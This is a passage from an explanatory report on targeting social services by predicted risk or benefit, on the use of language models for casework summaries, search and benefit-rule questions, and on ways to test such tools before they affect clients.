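Because Y measures harm, τ is negative when the service helps, and the benefit is the size of the drop in expected harm. Ranking by risk starts with the families with the highest E[Y(0) | X = x], while ranking by benefit starts with those whose expected harm would drop the most.

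Suppose an agency has 100 places and two groups of 100 families.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the service | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with the service | 38% | 12% |
| τ | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Harms prevented if the group gets all 100 places | 2 | 8 |

A risk model would rank group A first, and the agency would prevent two harms instead of eight. A more accurate risk model wouldn't help, because this one already predicts both groups' risks exactly.

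Staff may consider benefit even when the score doesn't, as *Better Together?* suggests that workers in the Colorado trial did.

### What trials show about risk and benefit

The two rankings differed sharply in a trial at the City University of New York. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed data on more than 53,000 students. The university had randomly chosen some of them to receive extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. In 2017 these reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

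The researchers then asked which students the university should remind if it could not remind everyone. Starting with students whose likelihood of applying was in the middle did best, and choosing those most likely to apply also did well. Choosing those least likely to apply, who might seem to need a reminder most, did very poorly. Reminding half the students, chosen in the best way, would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding them all. A reminder is only a little help, so it may be enough for a student who already means to apply but not for one who has dropped out.

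Liu and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in the American system for profiling people who claim unemployment benefits. The system requires those likely to stay on benefits longest to use employment and training services. Black and colleagues found in 2003 that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much these services helped.

Risk can be a reasonable guide to who will benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by expected benefit. They used five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes in Tennessee and two medical treatments. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more, although the estimates were imprecise. In the job training trial, the gain was about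 the same at every level of risk. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random.

The Tennessee trial was the only one in which choosing people by estimated benefit clearly beat choosing them by risk. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the other trials had too few people, or too little information about them, for a model to learn who would gain most. They also simulated a better model by giving it partial information about how each person had fared. Ranking by benefit then beat ranking by risk in all five trials. The simulation probably overstates what better data would achieve, because no agency could have this information and it lets a model pick out people who did well by luck.

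### Matching homeless households to services

Homelessness agencies offer several services, so they also have to decide which one suits each household. The Swiss job-centre system made this kind of recommendation. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) tested the idea on past records from a large American metropolitan area.

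The data covered 13,940 households that had used one of four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing (up to two years in shared accommodation with a case manager), rapid rehousing (up to two years of help with rent) or prevention (short-term help for people about to lose their homes). The outcome was whether a household asked for help again within two years of leaving the service. The area's hotline logged every request, so the records included people who asked and got no help.

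Kube and colleagues used a model that adds up many small decision trees to predict each household's chance of returning after each service. For each of 166 weeks, a second program then chose the assignment that would minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is household i's predicted chance of returning after service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if not. Each household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than had actually entered it that week.

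Suppose one of two households can get a prevention place and the other must go to a shelter. The first has a 40% chance of returning after a shelter stay and a 20% chance after prevention. The second has chances of 50% and 45%. The program gives the place to the first household, even though the second is at higher risk with either service. The expected number of returns is then 0.70, compared with 0.85 if the second household got the place.

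The estimated gain changed greatly between two versions of the study. Kube and colleagues published the first in 2019 as *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*.

| | 2019 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Households reassigned | 5,095 | 10,043 |
| Predicted returns with the services they actually got | 2,227 | 2,855 |
| Predicted returns with the best assignment | 1,624 | 2,611 |
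| Reduction | 27% | 8.5% |
| Households whose predicted chance of returning rose | 33% | 21% |

The 2023 paper reports a reduction of 5.57%, but that figure compares a prediction for the new assignment with the 2,765 households that actually returned. Comparing two predictions gives 8.5%. The later version used more households and fewer items of information about each. It also barred households from prevention if their circumstances ruled it out, which the first version's formula did not do. Both versions used the same area's records and the same kind of model, so such a large change is a reason not to rely on either figure.

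In the 2023 version, 3,522 households moved to a service with a lower predicted chance of returning, and 2,133 to one with a higher chance. The gains went mostly to people in greater need. Of the households that were already homeless when they entered the system, 80% did better and 10% did worse. Of those at imminent risk of losing their housing, 5% did better and 36% did worse. On average, the households that did worse had more children and higher incomes than those that did better.

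Some of those made worse off moved from prevention to a shelter, which raised their predicted chance of asking for help again by an average of three percentage points. That figure understates what they would lose, because the outcome counts only later requests for help. A family that spends months in a shelter counts the same as one that keeps its home, as long as neither asks again.

Kube and colleagues also tried a rule that no household's predicted chance of returning could rise by more than five percentage points. Predicted returns went up only slightly, from 2,611 to 2,644, so most of the gain didn't depend on making anyone much worse off.

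No household actually changed service, and caseworkers had not assigned the original services at random. If they gave prevention to people with helpful relatives, and nobody recorded the relatives, the model's estimate of prevention's benefit would include the relatives' help. The method also tends to overstate its success, because it selects for low predictions, including those that are low by mistake, and then uses the same predictions to measure the result.

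### Predicting homelessness in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County chooses people by risk, but is testing in a trial whether its service helps them. Its Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model built by the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, to find people who still have housing but are likely to lose it. The model uses linked county records of health care, benefits, arrests and homelessness services. People do not have to apply or show an eviction notice.

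*Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 for rent, debts and other needs. The programme costs a little over $12,000 per household and serves about 700 a year.

The Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025) reports that 24% of the people the model rated high-risk became homeless, compared with 7% of the full sample of about 47,000. These figures come from the data used to build the model. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) argues that the lab's work probably uses biased labels, because only a small share of homeless people use county services. People who become homeless without contacting the county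 could be wrongly counted as having avoided homelessness.

The randomised trial began in February 2023. More people qualify than the unit can serve, so staff pick people at random from the high-risk list for outreach (California Policy Lab slides, 2024). The unit doesn't contact the control group. The county also randomises how much money clients can get, to see whether an extra $2,000 makes enough difference to justify the cost (NACo County News).

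By September 2024, 35% of those assigned to outreach had enrolled. Partial enrollment dilutes any effect, as in the Swiss experiment. If enrolling cut homelessness by eight percentage points, the difference between everyone assigned to outreach and the control group would be only 2.8 points. The researchers therefore wanted about 1,000 people to enroll. They will follow everyone for 18 months and expect results in 2027.

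So far, the only outcome figures come from a pilot that did not assign people at random. Blackwell and colleagues compared 335 people who enrolled with 1,285 who did not enrol after staff tried to contact them, adjusting for recorded differences between the groups.

| Within 18 months of referral | Enrolled | Not enrolled, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% |
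| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |

The first difference is a 71% reduction, but that is about six people instead of 21. The second, a 14% reduction in the trial's main outcome, any record of homelessness, is not statistically significant. People who enrolled may also have had better prospects, since someone in the middle of an eviction, for example, is harder to reach and more likely to become homeless.

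A second analysis partly avoids this problem. The unit had assigned people to case managers at random, within groups based on household type and language, and those whose case managers enrolled more people had better outcomes. But these case managers may also have been better at helping their clients in other ways.

The trial should show whether the programme helps people on the high-risk list, but it can't show whether people ranked too low for the list would have gained more, because none of them are in the trial.

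### Why benefit is hard to estimate

An agency can learn about risk from people who went without a service, but to learn about benefit it also needs similar people who got it. Estimating τ from records therefore depends on exchangeability, which counterfactual risk models also assume, and the Los Angeles pilot shows how easily this assumption can fail. Burgh and Melo (2026) point out in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* that people also choose whether to take part, for reasons that researchers can't see.

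An agency that always serves the people with the highest scores also violates the positivity assumption, because it soon has no recent records of high-risk people who did not receive services. Choosing at random from a list of high-risk people, as Los Angeles does, keeps a comparison group.

Even a randomised trial may be too small. Suppose the agency in the worked example ran one with 1,000 families in each group and gave the service to half of each group. Among families without the service, risk would differ between the groups by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The benefit differs by only six points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the trial might not reveal which group gained more. A useful model would have to distinguish many more than two groups, which would require an even larger trial.

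### The case for serving those in greatest need

Ranking by benefit counts every prevented harm equally. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a stronger claim to help could still choose group A. On the figures above, they would have to value preventing a harm in group A more than four times as much as preventing one in group B. Sharma and Wilder found that, where ranking by benefit worked at all, a policymaker usually needed similarly unequal weights to prefer ranking by risk.

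Burgh and Melo study a different approach, which can judge a policy by the average outcome of the worst-off share of people. The average risk across all 200 families is 29% if group A gets the places and 26% if group B does. But for the half of families at highest risk, the average is 38% if group A gets the places and 40% if group B does, so a planner who looks only at that half would choose group A. Using goals of this kind moved places towards worse-off people in data on American college attendance, but did not change who got a place in data from a job training programme.

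A low estimate of benefit can also be misleading. The recorded outcome may miss much of what a service does, such as making a dangerous few months more bearable. The service may also suit some people badly because nobody designed it for them, in which case the agency should improve it before giving their places to others. Discrimination can also lower the estimate. If landlords turn away Black tenants, help with rent will appear to work less well for them, and ranking by benefit would then give them less help.

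The argument from need is stronger for some services than for others. A person sleeping in a car is already worse off than someone with a secure home, but being at high risk of future harm is different from already being harmed. Abuse is as bad for a child in group B as for one in group A, and choosing group A leaves six more children to suffer it. For a service that exists only to prevent such harm, this seems a good reason to rank by benefit when the estimates are sound. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to put need first, but they want agencies to state and debate those reasons openly.

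### When risk is a fair stand-in for benefit

If a service almost always prevents the harm, the benefit is about equal to the risk, and an agency can safely rank people by risk. Liu and colleagues give intensive homelessness prevention in Los Angeles as a possible example, provided the cash is extremely effective. The pilot gives little support for this, since about a quarter of those who enrolled had some record of homelessness within 18 months of referral. Some of these records may predate their enrollment, however.

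Ranking by risk also works for a much less effective service, if the service cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A service that removed a quarter of the risk would prevent ten harms in group A and five in group B. In the worked example, the service removes a twentieth of the risk in group A and two fifths in group B, so ranking by risk prioritizes the group that benefits less.

Athey and colleagues got good results from a slightly different assumption, that the reminder multiplied every student's odds of applying by the same amount. This simple model beat a more flexible one that estimated each student's benefit directly. A service that halves everyone's odds of harm helps people at medium risk most. It cuts a 10% risk by about five percentage points, a 50% risk by 17 and a 90% risk by eight.

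Even the highest-scoring children in Douglas County had only a 35% chance of removal. For risks in that range, a service that halved the odds of removal would lower the chance of removal most for the children at highest risk, so ranking by risk and ranking by expected benefit would choose the same families. To check whether its own service works this way, an agency would have to offer some places at random to people with middling scores as well as high ones.

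## Language models in casework

Social services use language models mainly to transcribe and summarise visits, search case files, answer questions about benefit rules and draft documents. Unlike a risk model, which turns an agency's records into a number, a language model can write those records. A mistake in them can mislead everyone who later relies on the file and distort any risk model built from it.

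Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or documents with agreed answers. A benchmark for summaries might check whether each sentence is true to the source. A social worker also needs to know who said what, and whether the summary left out anything that matters to the next reader.

### Transcribing and summarising visits

Social workers often take few notes during a visit so that they can give the person their full attention, which makes the report slower to write afterwards. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* describes how one London borough changed this. Software from a company called Beam transcribes the visit, summarises the transcript and produces text that staff can put into the case record. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, describes how such tools spread through the British public sector that year, including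 Beam's Magic Notes and Minute, which a government team built for councils. By the end of 2025, 85 local authorities were using one of these tools, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*

Developers commonly test transcription software by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This measure counts every error equally. If a client says "I have not thought about suicide" and the software misses the "not", that error adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the word error rate for a visit of perhaps 6,000 words.

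The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied the use of AI scribes in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic, but they had also caught serious mistakes, including gibberish around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. Interviews can't establish how often such mistakes happen, and Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, reports that councils had no detailed figures comparing the accuracy or bias of different tools.

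Social workers take full responsibility for the text. Some told the institute that they spent a few minutes checking it, and others spent hours. The public seems to care a lot about this check. Slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, describe an experiment that randomly assigned 1,127 carers to read about a social worker who took notes by hand, one who used Magic Notes and checked the summary, or one who used it without checking. The carers were fairly happy with the software if a person checked its output, and strongly disliked it otherwise. But they were judging a description and couldn't see how thorough the check was.

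### Summaries that treat men and women differently

For a social worker who was at the visit, a missing fact is harder to notice in a summary than an invented one. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, measured what summaries leave out. He took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's records and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the models.

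Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, showed no significant difference between men and women, but Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model that Google released the same year, did. Gemma used about 4% fewer words about physical health for women than for men, and 8% fewer about mental health. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair, it described the man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "health complications".

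Rickman also searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a term appeared in a summary but not in the notes being summarized. Gemma would have done well on a test for invented diagnoses, because its differences came mainly from leaving out women's problems.

The average differences were small, and nobody used the summaries to make a decision about care, so the study doesn't show that women would have received less help. It also excluded notes of more than 500 words and any that mentioned domestic violence, where changing the gender would have changed the situation. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. A council can't use the figures for the 2024 model to judge how its present software behaves, but it could repeat the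 test because Rickman published the code.

### Searching and sorting case files

Care records can cover decades, and Rickman notes that people have suffered avoidable harm because workers didn't know what was in them. A benchmark for searching such files would typically test whether a model can find a passage that answers a question, but in casework the answer may depend on who did something and whether the family's situation has changed since.

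Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used a language model to study casework at a large Canadian child welfare agency, which wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Each family has a service plan with activities, such as attending treatment for drug use. The researchers ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,031 notes from 100 families to identify whether each note showed work or progress on an activity in the plan. One of the researchers also read every note and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

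For families whose cases lasted less than five months, the model and the researcher agreed on 80% of notes. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 50% here, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Kappa fell to 0.40 for cases lasting about eight months to a year. In these cases, the model labelled as relevant 47% of the notes that the researcher considered irrelevant. Kappa was 0.47 for the longest cases, which interested the agency most.

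Some errors came from missing knowledge. One note recorded that hospital staff had put a mother on a "Form 1", which in Ontario allows a hospital to hold someone for a psychiatric assessment. The note named the hospital only by an acronym, and the model didn't connect her stay there with her goal of getting mental health treatment. Other errors came from the design of the test. The researchers had removed people's names for privacy, so if the plan required the father to do something, the model might count a note in which someone else did it. An agency that ran the model on its own computers with the names left in might get better results. The researchers also had the model judge progress from its own summary of each note, so anything the summary left out could not affect the answer.

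A better model would not remove all the disagreement. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating. The agency's staff struggled to decide whether this counted as progress. In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's arrest often made the plan outdated, so a model could match notes to the plan perfectly and still miss what the family now needed.

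*The Accuracy Trap*, discussed earlier, based its risk scores for Toronto families on the share of notes that a language model labeled as showing no progress. If that model also overstated progress in longer cases, the risk scores for families with longer cases would have been too low.

### How an omission can change eligibility

In England, adults qualify for care from their council if an illness or impairment leaves them unable to manage at least two of ten listed parts of daily life, such as eating properly and keeping clean, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. People who can wash without help still count as unable to if washing causes them significant pain or takes much longer than normal.

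In a hypothetical case, Margaret, who is 81, tells a social worker that she can no longer cook. She adds that she still washes herself, but that since a fall, washing hurts and takes most of the morning. The software transcribes every word correctly, then writes this summary: "Margaret needs help with meals. She washes independently." The social worker checks the summary at the end of a long day, finds nothing false and saves it to the file.

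Six months later, another worker reviews Margaret's care and has a language model draft the assessment from her file. The draft lists only one thing she can't manage, when there should be two. The worker doesn't ask her about washing again because the form already has an answer. Based on this assessment, Margaret no longer qualifies, and the council stops her help with meals.

| Test | Would it catch the omission? |
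|---|---|
| Word error rate | No, because the transcript is correct |
| Compare each sentence of the summary with the transcript | Probably not, because she does wash without help |
| Change the client's gender, as Rickman did | Only if the model keeps the detail for a man |
| List the facts that eligibility depends on and count how many reach the summary | Yes, if the list includes pain and time taken |
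| Ask Margaret to read the summary | Perhaps, if she realises that the detail matters |
| Have one worker decide from the recording and another from the summary | Yes, if they reach different decisions |

Counting the facts that reach the summary is the most direct test, but someone has to list the facts to look for, based on the local rules. A list for England would not suit Scotland, where councils use different criteria. Comparing two workers' decisions covers details that nobody thought to list, but workers also disagree when they have the same information, so the council would need to compare many cases and keep the recordings long enough to do it.

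### Answering questions about benefit rules

The best evidence on how language models affect caseworkers' answers comes from Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied staff at non-profit organisations who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit. They wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, based on mistakes that government auditors often find, and experts checked the answers to this benchmark. The right answer to some questions depends on the client. For example, a 70-year-old can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from income, but a 40-year-old without a disability can't.

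The researchers randomly assigned 125 caseworkers to answer 45 of these questions with or without suggestions from a chatbot. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, had written the suggestions in advance. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong so that the results would still be useful as models improved.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the answers right, compared with 76% for those whose suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot's suggestions would do more good than harm.

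| Difficulty for caseworkers | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so the chatbot must be right more than four times as often as it is wrong to improve accuracy. On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps, because caseworkers' accuracy is already low. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% figure is rough. But it shows why an agency can't rely on one overall accuracy score to decide whether its staff should use a chatbot for routine questions.

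Better models would solve only part of the problem. When every suggestion was correct, caseworkers still got only 65% of the hard questions right, because they often rejected good advice. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation of 0.04).

The experiment differed from ordinary work in ways that probably made the chatbot look more useful. The researchers asked caseworkers not to search the web or use other tools, so the chatbot was compared only with their memory. Caseworkers didn't have to work out what to ask, and experts had picked the most helpful version of each correct suggestion. The multiple-choice format may have helped too. The chatbot that inspired the study, which the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, got 85% of a set of 89 questions right in multiple-choice form, but 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

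Nava also tried the chatbot in real work, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations that Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of those with access used it, and they entered an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. The 40% improvement in accuracy that the developers report is an estimate from the experiment with hypothetical clients, not the pilot. The pilot was inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less demanding.

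Benefit rules also change. A federal law passed in 2025 ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees and people granted asylum, so some of the benchmark's answers may need updating. A chatbot that relied on the old rules could score well on an outdated benchmark and give a refugee the wrong answer.

### Drafting questions for benefit claims

Colorado tested a language model with the officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends one or both of them further questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 46,000 examples to suggest topics and draft these questions. They chose a model that could run on the state's own secure computers because claimants' data could not leave those computers.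 Agencies with similar restrictions can't assume that results for the most capable commercial models apply to the models they can use.

Eight officials worked on past claims, with the model one week and without it the next. They produced 788 drafts. The state's quality reviewers compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials found the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. On average it saved four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sped up some simple claims, but on complicated ones the officials spent the time they saved on editing. The reviewers didn't significantly prefer the drafts written with its help. Those drafts had 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8, which would mean more work for the people answering them.

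The tool would have looked much better if the researchers had compared it only with the state's past work. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the original questions in 31%. But they also preferred the questions officials wrote without the model during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been more skilled than average, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew researchers were studying them.

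Magesh and colleagues argue that the model would probably help in a crisis, when agencies hire many inexperienced staff. There is some support for this, as two officials said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. But two people are too few to show that it would help new staff in general, and the trial didn't reproduce the pressure of a crisis.

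### Time, records and clients

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 British social workers who worked 45 hours a week on average. They spent 29 of those hours on a computer or paperwork and 11 with children and families. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI could "almost halve" the time spent on paperwork. That could free about 14 hours a week, more than the surveyed social workers spent with children and families.

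Many of the social workers in the institute's study said they had saved time. Colorado's officials show why an agency should measure the time saved as well as ask about it, and the measurement should include time spent checking. If software cuts the writing of a report from 90 minutes to 20 and a careful check takes 40, the social worker saves 30 minutes with the check and 70 without it. A manager who looked only at time would therefore favour a worker who skipped the check. One team leader told the institute that employers might later use the time saved to raise caseloads, which would leave less time for checking.

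Evidence on the quality of records is more limited. A generated summary should be compared with the note a busy social worker would have written, and Parker accepts that the software may do as well or better. Rickman compared summaries with each other, and Moon and colleagues compared a model's labels with a researcher's. Of these studies, only the Colorado trial compared staff's work on the same cases with and without a model, and it tested questions to claimants, not case notes. A good document also has to reach the person who needs it. Reinmund and colleagues describe a system that generated patients' medical histories, but doctors rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

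None of these studies measured whether clients were better off. Colorado's claims were already closed, so nobody received the new questions. Government Transformation reported that the institute warned councils were putting efficiency ahead of evidence about the effect on vulnerable people. Gosciak and colleagues considered measuring whether more people received SNAP, but too many other things affect that number. It could also fall even as caseworkers' advice improved, because a more accurate answer may be that a client doesn't qualify.

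## Testing a tool before it affects clients

Colorado tested its language model on closed unemployment claims, so a badly drafted question could not harm a claimant. Agencies can take similar precautions with a risk score. Of the five methods below, the later ones cover more of the steps from score to outcome but depend on more assumptions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Level of transfer it can support |
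|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | Older records to build the model, newer ones to test it | Accuracy on newer cases | Predictions |
| Another place | A second agency's past records | Accuracy in that agency | Predictions |
| Silent running | Live cases, with scores hidden from staff | Accuracy on live data, and how often staff and score disagree | Predictions, and a limit on how many decisions could change |
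| Simulated cases | Written or closed cases that workers judge with and without the score | Changes in their judgements | Decisions, under test conditions |
| Off-policy evaluation | Past cases, decisions and outcomes | Estimated outcomes under a new decision rule | Outcomes, if the assumptions hold and staff follow the rule |

### Later years

Developers often test a model on a random share of the old cases. One example is a tool that Los Angeles County's child welfare department introduced in August 2021, which alerts supervisors to the 10% of investigations with the highest predicted chance of a foster care placement within two years. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues built the model on 75% of the reports that the county investigated in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the other 25% (*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, 2022). The AUC was 0.83. Of the children in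 the top 10%, 57% entered foster care, and these children made up 41% of all who did. About a third of all placements resulted from the investigation already under way, so an alert would have left little time to prevent them.

Both sets of cases came from the same two years, so the test can't show how well the model ranked families in 2021, after the pandemic began. A stricter test would use older reports to build the model and newer ones to test it, with a gap in between. If a model goes live in January 2018 and predicts removal within two years, it can learn only from reports made before January 2016, because the outcomes of later reports are still incomplete. A developer who built it on reports from 2016 and tested it on reports from 2017 would be using outcomes that nobody knew at the time.

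### Machine learning in English children's services

In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, published one of the more demanding tests of this kind. Over 18 months, it built models for four councils in different regions, using three to seven years of records. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), practitioners at each council chose two outcomes to predict. Most of these outcomes were about whether a case would become more serious, for example whether a child would go on a child protection plan or into care within 6 to 12 months of a contact with the council.

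The researchers built four versions of each model to test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well the models did when trained only on earlier cases, as they would be in real use.

The researchers decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision was above 0.65, a threshold they considered too low for actual use. To calculate average precision, a researcher ranks the children from highest score to lowest. At each child who has the outcome, the researcher notes the precision, which is the share of children up to that point who have the outcome, and then averages these figures. If two children have the outcome and the model ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1 and then 2/4, so the average is 0.75. A model that ranked children at random would score about the same as the share of children with the outcome, which was between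 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes and 17% for the other.

None of the models reached the threshold. CYP Now reports that there were 24 models, although four versions for each of eight outcomes would make 32. Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65, but a model with an AUC of that size can still have low precision when the outcome is rare, as with the invented agency's flags.

On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. These results are poor but much better than chance. If 5% of children have an outcome, random flags would be right 5% of the time, compared with about 40% for these models. CYP Now's advice to consider whether such predictions are "any better than guessing" is therefore too harsh. The missed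 children are a more serious problem, because a low score could discourage a social worker from pursuing a valid concern. The threshold also does not show how well social workers would have predicted the same outcomes.

Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, the centre's executive director, had found a large benefit from text in earlier research in a single borough. He told Community Care that text was probably more vulnerable to change over time, because councils changed their systems and ways of working, and staff left. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, but older data was unlikely to help. The researchers used text-processing methods from 2020, so their result may not apply to the language models agencies can use now.

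The centre also polled 129 social workers. The most popular use for such a tool was finding families who needed early help, but only 26% supported it, and 34% said agencies should not use predictive tools at all.

### Another place

A second agency can run a model on its own past cases before adopting it. The Epic sepsis model failed this kind of test when outside researchers tried it on their own patients. Passing would show that the predictions transfer, but the agency may also want to know whether a benefit found elsewhere would transfer. The transport formula estimates this from a trial in the first place and a description of the clients in the second:

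P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P refers to the place that ran the trial, and P* to the place considering the tool. The outcome is y, and z stands for the client characteristics that affect the result. The notation do(x) means that someone deliberately set x, which here is whether staff have the tool, rather than letting agencies choose whether to adopt it. The formula weights the trial outcome for each type of client by how common that type is in the new place.

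Suppose a county's trial finds that the tool cuts the rate of later harm from 20% to 14% among families with a long history of reports, and leaves the rate among other families at 5%. Half of the county's families have a long history, so the overall rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. In a second county, where only a tenth of families have a long history, the estimated overall rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% without the tool and 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.9% with it. The expected benefit there is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3 in the first county.

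The calculation assumes that P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z), which means that families of the same type would have the same outcomes in both counties if both used the tool or if neither did. Every type of family in the second county must also have appeared in the trial. If the tool worked in the first county because it led families to a good home-visiting service, and the second county has no such service, the equation is false, and reweighting by family history can't correct for this.

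### Silent running

During a silent run, the agency's system scores each new report as it would in normal use, but staff don't see the score. This can reveal technical faults before they affect clients. Only 22% of Allegheny's early scores were exactly right, so an analyst who recalculated five at random before the launch would have had about a one in 2,000 chance of finding no errors.

Los Angeles County made a small check of this kind. After installing the model on the county's servers, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues picked 32 reports at random, involving 152 people, and compared the live source records with the model's inputs. They corrected the inconsistencies they found and checked again. A sample this size will catch a common fault but can miss a rarer one. If a fault affects 5% of reports, there is a 19% chance that none of the 32 will have it.

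A longer silent run can also show how many decisions the tool might change. At the invented agency, staff who never see the flags investigate 600 of the 1,000 flagged reports, so following every flag would add at most 400 investigations a year. The agency can learn this without waiting for outcomes, but if the tool predicts removal within two years, measuring its accuracy takes two more years. Accuracy is easier to interpret when measured during a silent run than after launch, because a score staff can't see can't prompt an investigation that leads to a removal.

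During silent running, when staff can't see the tool's scores, the agency must decide what to do about a child whose score is alarming. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development once proposed scoring families and following those at high risk to see whether the predicted maltreatment occurred. Critics found it unacceptable to watch these children without responding, and the plan went on hold. Silent running can be defended on the grounds that families get the same response they would have had without the tool, and that nobody yet knows whether the scores deserve attention. But this defence weakens as evidence accumulates that the scores are accurate. An agency could have an independent reviewer check the few highest-scoring reports that staff close, accepting that this will slightly distort the test.

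### Simulated cases with real workers

Workers can test a tool without affecting anyone by judging written case descriptions or closed cases with and without its score. Coston and colleagues list three ways to make such a study resemble ordinary work: choosing tasks like those in the field, recruiting people like those who do the job, and comparing how they behave in both settings. For a hotline, this could mean giving current screeners recorded calls and their usual time limit, then checking whether they screen in about the same share of reports as they do at work.

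Workers should record their own judgement before they see the score. Researchers often measure reliance by how often people switch to a tool's answer, but a worker who sensibly trusts their own judgement may still be wrong, because outcomes depend partly on chance. A better standard, described by Liu and colleagues, is how well an ideally rational person would do with both the worker's judgement and the model's prediction. Calculating it requires workers' judgements and model predictions, made independently, for a representative set of cases.

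The study should also include some deliberately wrong scores, like the wrong suggestions in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment. But a session of a few hours can't show whether the score's effect will fade over months, as it did in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

### The audit of Denmark's child protection tool

Invented cases can also expose faults in a model before any worker sees it. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) used them to audit Decision Support, a Danish tool inspired by Allegheny's. It scored notifications, or reports of concern about a child. The auditors obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request, but its developers declined to share their code and evaluation results.

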